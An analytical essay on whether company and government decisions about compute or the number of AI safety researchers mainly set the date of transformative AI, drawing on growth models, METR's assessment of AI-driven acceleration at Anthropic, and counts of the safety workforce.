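# What sets the date of transformative AI: company and government decisions, or the number of AI safety researchers

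## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. A few large companies are trying to build it. A much smaller group of people works on AI safety, which means preventing severe harm from advanced AI through technical research or policy. Most of their work is more useful if it is finished before transformative AI arrives, so they care a good deal about when that will be. Some of them think the date depends on what companies and governments decide about computing power, product releases and regulation, while others think it depends on how many people work on safety.

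### Transformative AI and timelines

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term twice for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version gives three descriptions, any one of which is enough:

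- AI systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

He meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which refers to a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system could lack many human abilities and still count as transformative.

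The rough and detailed versions can give dates that are years apart, because the rough one concerns what happens to the world and the detailed one mostly concerns what AI systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and the training of doctors. A slow regulator could therefore delay transformative AI in the rough sense without changing its date in the detailed sense.

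A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as probabilities spread over years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when AI could take over the world if its goals went wrong and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks a single year leaves out nearly everything a forecaster believes. He gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred, while other forecasters expect such AI much sooner.

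Every timeline also includes guesses about politics, stated or not. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord calls it a common mistake to forecast when AI *could* arrive instead of when it *will*. A treaty, a moratorium or a change in what researchers are willing to build could make the second date later than the first. One commenter on the forum post *Enough about AI timelines* treated a timeline as the distribution of the most important decisions about building transformative AI. Those decisions are worth forecasting, but defining a timeline that way assumes that decisions set the date, which is the point in dispute.

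### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the product of the two.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, its methods are five times as efficient, so it could train an equally capable model with 20 units. If it uses 100 units again, it gets a model that would have taken 500 units under the old methods. If it has also bought more chips and uses 300 units, its effective compute is 1,500 units, fifteen times what it was a year earlier.

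Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a real example of this. It compares GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with the company's later gpt-oss-20b. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which works out to a gain of two to five times a year. The essay appeared in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, but the views in it are the author's own. The gain includes better training data, which the author suspects accounts for much of it. The author's best guess for the overall rate, counting all stages of training, is about ten times a year, with an 80% range of two to fifty. Growth in compute is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at five times a year since 2020 for the training of leading language models, a doubling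 every 5.2 months.

Some forecasters use these units to measure how far away a milestone is. The AI Futures Project, for instance, estimates how much effective compute a developer would need to build an AI that it would rather keep than its human programmers. The forecast date then depends on how long developers take to reach that amount.

### Three questions that get run together

Arguments about "what matters for timelines" often mix three questions: what moves the date of transformative AI, how much safety work people will have done by then, and what one more person or one more decision can change.

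Take an invented case. There are 1,000 safety researchers, and transformative AI is five years off. They will do 5,000 researcher-years of work, a researcher-year being one person's full-time research for a year. Now a donor doubles the field overnight. The total becomes 10,000 researcher-years. The recruits study how to detect deception in AI models and how to write testing rules, and none of them designs chips or trains a larger model, so the date stays put. Suppose instead that a law holds up the largest training runs for a year. The date moves by a year and the original 1,000 people do 6,000 researcher-years, which is the argument for buying time. Doubling the field does far more for the amount of safety work than the law does, and nothing at all for the date. (Real recruits need training, and some research has to happen in sequence, so doubling the people would not quite double the useful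 work.)

What one person can change is a separate question. A chief executive's decision about a data centre may shift the date by more than a thousand researchers could, but that is little help to someone choosing a career who will never make such a decision. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a given date from "leverage", the difference a person's efforts would make if that date turned out to be right. Leverage in this sense doesn't depend on whether anyone can move the date. For reducing the risk that AI takes over, the paper finds the highest leverage on timelines of two to ten years, nearer two for people who can start work now and nearer ten for donors.

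### What counts as a decision, and who counts as the workforce

A company or government decision here means a choice that somebody with authority could have made differently, including the choice to let something go ahead. Companies decide how much to spend on chips and data centres, when to begin a larger training run, how to divide compute between capability research and safety research, and when to release a model. Releasing a model affects the date because it brings in money for the next round. It also lets competitors train their own models on the released model's outputs, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation spreads capabilities but cannot directly advance the best ones, since it needs a stronger model to copy. Governments decide on export controls for chips, testing and licensing rules, permits, and subsidies.

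Chip prices are a borderline case. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more AI chip performance each year since 2023. Thousands of decisions contributed to that improvement, but no single company or government could easily reverse it, so it belongs with hardware trends.

The safety workforce is everyone working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, counted in full-time equivalents. It includes safety staff at the companies that build the most capable models, as well as people in universities, non-profits and government institutes. It excludes engineers who make a product more reliable for ordinary business reasons, though this distinction is unclear inside a company. It also excludes AI systems, and that may become a serious omission, since Forethought expects that hiring AI workers for safety research could scale far more easily than hiring people.

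### The positions

People who think company and government decisions set the date point out that somebody chooses to pay for every new model. According to *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the constant pursuit of new frontier models is a corporate decision made under market incentives, not a requirement of the technology. That seems right about the industry as a whole, but it is less clear that one company with rivals close behind could change the date by choosing otherwise.

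Others say the size of the safety workforce matters because safety work needs people. Forethought considers a case in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027. It expects talent to be scarcer than money in that case, because there would be little time to train anyone. This argument is about how much safety work gets done, so one can accept it and still think that decisions set the date.

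The two views are compatible if safety researchers matter because they change decisions. The post *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* argues that AI companies try to please researchers because the companies need their labour, and that researchers have roughly twelve months to use this influence before it fades as AI does more of the work. If so, the number of researchers matters because it gives them bargaining power. But in this argument that power belongs to the people who build the models, and many of them do not work on safety.

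Others think neither factor has much influence. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies appear and in what order. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They add that the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

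These cases are good evidence that removing one inventor or one company changes little, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when everybody stops together. The GPT-4 example is also weaker than it looks, because the three infer the available compute from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which reflects companies' decisions to buy chips. More important, the three claim that delay cannot prevent the outcome, but they concede that bans and barriers can cause delay, which is the issue in a dispute about dates.

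In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers that people can steer which technologies come first. Both sides use human cloning as a test case. Ord attributes its absence to a moral norm among researchers, who stopped wanting to do it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a single generation of restraint proves little, because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, while AI gives one immediately. Their argument is stronger on that point, but a norm that held for even five years would matter a great deal to an AI timeline.

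Both factors could also matter little compared with technical difficulty. Bengio and colleagues consider anything from a standstill to a dramatic acceleration by 2030 plausible, depending partly on whether present methods run out of data or energy, or stop working as well. Markets also limit companies' choices. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If customers do not pay enough to justify that spending, companies may cut back sharply regardless of what their executives want.

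### A test for "mainly"

One can ask how far the date of transformative AI would shift under a realistic change in each factor. Effective compute is a product, so nobody can say which factor is mainly responsible for it, just as nobody can say whether a field's area is due mainly to its length or its width. Showing that a factor is indispensable doesn't settle the question either, since AI needs electricity and hardly anyone would say that electricity sets the date.

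If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a one-off cut by a factor *k* delays every later milestone by log *k* / log *g* years. Halving the compute in every training run from now on, while letting it keep growing at the old rate, causes a delay of one doubling time, 5.2 months, if there is no algorithmic progress, and less if there is. Stopping the growth altogether causes a much longer delay. The table assumes a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, a figure invented for illustration. Its three rates of algorithmic progress are the best guess and the two ends of the 80% range given in the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter.

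| Algorithmic progress per year | Time to the milestone on trend | Delay if compute halves once | Delay if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.0 years | 3.6 months | 7.0 years |
| 10× | 1.8 years | 2.1 months | 1.2 years |
| 50× | 1.3 years | 1.5 months | 6 months |

So the same decision, to stop adding compute, could delay transformative AI by half a year or by seven years, depending on a number that nobody knows well. Even these figures assume that methods would keep improving at the same pace without more compute. That is doubtful, because the essay presents evidence that some improvements help mostly at large scale. If methods improved more slowly, the delay would be longer. A realistic change would also take time to have an effect. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already made many of the spending decisions behind the next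 two years of training.

Safety researchers are not a factor in the multiplication, so they can move the date only by affecting something that is. They might leave capability research, reducing its workforce, publish a safety finding that also makes models more capable, or persuade a company or government to choose differently. Any realistic change in their number is also modest. As a guide to growth, Forethought uses the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's people and has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, doubling takes three to seven years.

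When researchers bring about a decision that delays transformative AI, the delay counts as an effect of both factors. But the number of researchers matters only to the extent that a smaller group would have failed, and one well-placed adviser may sometimes be enough.

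## What models of AI progress take as inputs

A cut in compute causes a longer delay when methods improve slowly in the meantime. But methods improve partly through experiments, which also need compute, so anyone modeling AI progress has to decide how compute affects methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made about the simplest assumption possible, that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. From this they derived that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of AI capabilities.

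These models measure capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

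### From compute to time horizon

The model has five quantities:

- *Y* is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- *C* is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.
- *E* is experimental compute, the operations that go into trying out research ideas.
- *A* is the algorithmic multiplier, which converts training compute into effective compute.
- *t* is time in years.

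Whitfill and colleagues first assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and nothing else:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

*F* can be any smooth function.

They take their other assumption from the economics of innovation, where it is a standard way to describe how research turns into new ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here λ measures how strongly extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both are positive. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of the methods, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If experimental compute stayed the same, *A* would keep rising, the fraction would shrink, and progress in methods would slow towards nothing. For methods to improve at a steady rate, *E*^λ has to grow as fast as *A*^β. Writing *g* for the yearly growth rate of a quantity, in logarithms, that means

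$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Progress in methods settles at this rate whatever its starting rate. Compute has been growing so fast that any difference from this rate halves within months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the period before it settles.

The growth of the time horizon then follows from the first assumption. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute is *A* times *C*, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, and

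$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A) = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{C+E}$$

The last step assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute, *C* + *E*.

This is still not quite proportionality, because γ could change as models get better. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ was constant up to 2025, because the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates, which could only happen if γ was constant. If γ stays constant, the growth of the time horizon is a fixed multiple of the growth of compute.

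The causal claim comes from the two assumed equations, and the historical trends only supply a number for them. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other, so OpenAI's payroll would pass the same test.

For example, if a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows from one working day to sixteen in 16 months. (METR's revised estimate, from January 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.) If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, so that compute grows about 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, each doubling takes eight months and the same advance takes 32 months.

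### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, can be used to test whether γ is constant. Each family comes in several sizes, which the developer built with nearly the same methods, so *A* stays fixed while *C* varies. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families.

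Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for most of the variation left after allowing for those starting levels, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which left the largest model with little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute gives a time horizon nearly three times as long.

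The fit is decent, but Whitfill and colleagues rightly don't regard it as decisive. They had only two model families. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured those for Llama directly but less carefully than METR usually does. A curve that bends downwards fits slightly better (R² of 0.972), and if it is right, a slowdown in compute causes much longer delays.

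The test also checks only half of the model. Because it holds methods fixed, it can show how compute turns into capability, but not whether experimental compute is what improves the methods. The model's estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. That interval is so wide that it is hard to say what drives the progress.

### What happens if OpenAI's spending slows

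To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on these tasks by seven years.

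The harder milestone is delayed more because a smaller share of the progress towards it happens during the fast years. Suppose progress runs at full speed for two years and at half speed from then on. A milestone that was three years away arrives after four, while one that was six years away arrives after ten. If returns to compute diminish, as in the curve that bends downwards, the delays are longer still, and AI can do week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

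The calendar dates are outdated because METR's trend has since become much steeper. The delays are more interesting, because nobody in this scenario is trying to slow AI down. One company expects to increase its spending less quickly, for commercial reasons, and a milestone arrives four to seven years later. If the model is roughly right, spending decisions have a very large effect on the date, although this result largely follows from making compute the only input.

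### Where people come in

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation for algorithmic progress:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}$$

*L* is the amount of research labour, and α is its weight relative to experimental compute. The long-run growth of the time horizon becomes

$$g_Y = \gamma\left[g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big((1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\,g_L\Big)\right]$$

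The model for OpenAI uses an α of 0.67, a λ/β of 0.95 and a staff that grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. With these values, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the four doublings take 29 months instead of 32.

Although labour has twice the weight of compute in research, hiring contributes little to progress because staff numbers grow slowly. If training compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, a complete hiring freeze would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 12%, and a complete freeze on compute would slow it by about 88%.

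The same formula gives a rough estimate of the delay if capability researchers quit. Suppose 5% of them leave for safety work and nobody replaces them. Methods end up about 3% less efficient, and every later milestone comes about five days later. If half of them leave, the delay is a little over two months. This estimate treats all researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't, and assumes that the company keeps its budget after losing half of them. Still, it suggests that researchers changing jobs would not change the date much unless very many of them left or those who left were very unusual.

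*L* is the number of capability researchers. The growth figure of 1.6 is for OpenAI's staff in general, presumably including its safety staff, but they serve only as a proxy for the people who improve algorithms. Neither version of the model uses the number of people working on AI safety as an input.

The model's omission of safety researchers is not evidence either way about their influence. Whitfill and colleagues didn't estimate the effect of safety researchers. They left them out, along with lawyers and electricians, because they were modelling how compute and ideas become capability. If safety researchers persuaded a government to limit training runs, *C* would grow more slowly and the model would give a later date, but the equations would not show who had caused the delay.

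Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving labour out of the main version was also an assumption, which they made because it was plausible and kept the algebra simple. They point out that it excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Their forecasts hold only until such a process begins, if one ever does.

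### When AI does some of the research

The same algebra would apply if AI systems supplied part of *L*, and AI labour can grow much faster than the number of human staff. If effective labour grew fivefold a year, as training compute does, the time horizon would grow about 30% faster than with human staff alone. To double the pace in the long run, effective labour would have to grow about seventyfold every year. A sudden jump in labour would speed up progress more at first, but the effect would fade as ideas got harder to find.

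By 2026 there was some evidence of such a jump. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to make such a claim, so an outside check was valuable. The most thorough one is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, compute figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

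METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

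Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. This drop suggests that some of the change may be peculiar to Anthropic. METR notes that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The benchmarks also over-represent tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI may be improving more slowly at less well-defined work. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

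Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The doubling is best treated as a judgement by informed people who saw evidence they could not publish.

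### How productive would researchers have to be?

The share of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI is less certain than the speed-up itself, because benchmark scores measure how fast models improve but not why. Most of the other evidence is about how much more people get done with AI, and the estimates vary enormously.

At the high end, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites a METR report in which staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The estimate comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed, and METR saw reasons to suspect that even those answers were too high.

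*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) estimates uplift from code output instead of asking people. It starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But Kwa argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that researchers' output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with him, and equal code quality is a big assumption.

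METR (2026) ran a controlled trial with software developers and measured only small speed-ups from AI. By then, many developers expected so much help from AI that some of its keenest users, and the tasks where it would have helped most, were missing from the data. METR therefore thinks the result is probably a lower bound.

Comparing these numbers with a doubling of progress requires a rule for how labour becomes progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. The table below applies this rule and assumes, only for illustration, that better methods normally supply half of the growth in effective compute and that the other half, from larger training runs, continues at its usual rate.

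| Gain in research labour from AI | Speed-up in methods, research compute on trend | Overall speed-up, research compute on trend | Overall speed-up if research compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 3× | 1.8× | 1.4× | 2× |
| 5× | 2.4× | 1.7× | 3× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 2.5× | 6.5× |

A claim of twelvefold productivity could therefore be consistent with a twofold speed-up if research compute stayed near its trend. If research compute had also risen twelvefold above trend, progress would be far faster than anything METR observed. The gains in METR's survey are too small to double the pace of progress on their own, so either Anthropic's researchers get much more from AI than the survey's respondents did, or something besides AI labour sped up.

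### Does compute still set the pace?

METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. If so, the simple model of Whitfill and colleagues can't explain a doubling in the pace of progress, because in that model the pace doubles only when the growth rate of compute doubles. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already cast doubt on the assumption of a steady historical rate. It reported in April that three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer and are mainly a change in method.

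Tadepalli brings compute back in by arguing that researchers who get more done have more ideas to test. Their company then has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Because both inputs rise, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in logarithms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

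The argument starts from how much Anthropic had reason to increase its research compute. It is harder to establish from outside whether Anthropic actually increased it that much, since the company redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The meaning of a share is also somewhat ambiguous here. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit the result to AI, to the purchase, or to both. Knowing about the purchase is more useful for somebody deciding what to regulate, and Tadepalli concludes that the case for limits on research compute gets stronger.

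What would happen if AI labour kept growing and research compute did not? Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research output *R* is

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and each limits how much the other can add. For example, if ρ is −1 and both inputs start at 1, even infinite labour can only double *R*, because there are not enough chips to test the ideas. When ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Greenblatt's rule is the case where ρ is zero, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less.

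Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether research compute and labour are substitutes or complements, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two inputs looked like substitutes when the model included only total compute and labour, but like complements when it accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as frontier models grow. This is limited evidence, because the data are patchy, cover four companies over about a decade, and all come from before AI systems did a noticeable amount of research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its current one.

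### Feedback in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes AI systems' contribution to AI research, which Whitfill and colleagues left out. In the model, effective compute determines how much coding AI systems can take over and how good their research taste is, meaning their skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. More coding labour lets a company run more experiments, within the limits of its chips, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. Both speed up the improvement of methods, which raises effective compute and so makes the next AI systems better researchers. The model also includes human labour, but this is again the labour of people who write code and choose experiments for capability research.

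*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists including Whitfill, shows that the net acceleration from such a loop depends on the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a step's output when its input rises by 1%. Suppose that a 1% gain in capability leads, after one round of the loop, to a further gain of 0.5%. That leads to 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on, until the gains total 2% and the loop has doubled the original gain. If each 1% gain led to a further gain of more than 1%, the gains would grow from round to round and the acceleration would sustain itself. From a rough calculation in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loops were not yet strong enough for that but seemed to be getting stronger.

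METR's report came out seven weeks later and surprised the people who ran the AI Futures Model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's numbers imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November 2026 below 4%. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers' gains from AI were noticeable but probably too small for a large acceleration.

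Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the table above, that speedup requires a fivefold gain in labour.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model's equations and ranges of possible parameters, running it many times, and discarding every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the remaining runs, an AI that a company would prefer to a whole team of the best human researchers arrives five to seven months sooner than in a simple extrapolation that leaves out further acceleration. This moves the median forecast to early 2027. The difference is partly because the remaining runs start with better research taste. When they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, the forecasts moved later again, because those runs had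 a slower rate of growth.

Filtering is a sensible first response to a surprise, but if a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the runs that remain have unusual combinations of parameters and may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out where the model had gone wrong and came to no strong conclusion. A feedback loop does not by itself imply an early date. In February 2026, Kwa built a version with only eight parameters, and METR's *Notes* list its forecast as 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

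In a model where AI systems do some of the AI research, a cut in compute has two opposing effects. These systems run on chips, so a limit on a company's total compute would reduce its training runs, its experiments and much of its research labour, which should make the delay longer than in a model where all the researchers are human. But the company's existing AI systems would keep improving its methods with the remaining chips. If labour and compute are complements, these systems would soon run out of experiments they had the compute to run, and whoever controlled the chips would still largely control the date. If the two are substitutes, the same limit would cause a much shorter delay, especially if it was imposed late.

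## The size of the safety workforce and what more people or more time would add

None of these models has an input for people who work on safety. Knowing how many there are helps in judging what more would add, and the field is small enough that one person can estimate the number from its organisations' websites.

### Counting the safety workforce

The most detailed public count of the AI safety workforce was first made in 2022 and came to about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. A second count, in September 2025, came to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, or 1,100 in all.

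For the second count, the author looked for organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then read team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has about 70 organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute with an estimated 50 people, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15.

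Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is 40% a year, but some of the increase came from a more complete list. Curves fitted to the 2025 data give about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff. The technical rate is probably too low, because the data use each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, which makes the early field look bigger than it was. For example, they include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. At the fitted rates, the total would have reached about 1,400 by September 2026.

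Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. The technical list includes one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is listed with 10 people, put the real number at about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed with 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to transformative AI.

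The count probably misses more people than it counts twice. It leaves out several Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety problems without calling their work AI safety. One reader noticed that the author had always revised past years' counts upwards, and suggested that the true technical count might be 50% to 100% higher. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical people, and 1,400 to 1,700 in all. The figure of fewer than 100 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined also looks low.

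The AI safety workforce is tiny compared with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in the UK in 2023. It is hard to say what follows from that, because the number of people needed varies widely between problems, from about 400,000 for the Apollo programme to one for the law of gravitation.

### Trainees and the people who could supervise them

The field may now be growing much faster than 25% a year. AI safety research fellowships, which give newcomers a period of supervised work, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of the 2026 fellows did so, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field within a year, and the workforce would more than double.

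That is unlikely. MATS is unusually prestigious, and short or remote programmes probably place fewer of their fellows. There would also have to be jobs for them. In interviews, hiring managers said they are short of experienced researchers, so they choose only newcomers who can work with little supervision. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still leave places empty.

Many more people want to join the field than are able to train newcomers. One more research manager might make several juniors useful, while one more junior may just take up a manager's time. AI is widening this gap by taking over tasks that organisations used to give to beginners. Calculations that treat every new person as one average researcher, including those below, therefore overestimate what juniors add and probably underestimate what senior people add.

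### How many people work on capabilities

The number of capability researchers is much less certain. The figure people often quote, 30,000, comes from a forum comment in 2022, whose author offered it as a guess and put a question mark after it. Somebody replied that only about 3,000 of them were really pushing the frontier, and only about 30 of the 300 alignment researchers. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

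Company filings give more reliable numbers, but they count all employees. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or about 2.7 times a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Those totals include salespeople, lawyers and the company's own safety researchers. Several thousand seems a reasonable estimate for capability researchers at the frontier companies, and 30,000 might be right for a broader group whose work eventually reaches those companies. The choice between these figures substantially affects estimates of what would happen if some of the researchers left.

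Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of output. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if research has sped up far less than coding, the number of engineers doesn't capture the change in output.

### When AI systems do the safety research

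Counts of the safety workforce now need to include AI systems, which could be left out without harm in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August, where an agent-workday is one AI agent running for eight hours. Before June, agents' total running time was less than the time people had worked. By October, agent use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

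An agent's workday is worth much less than a person's on some tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

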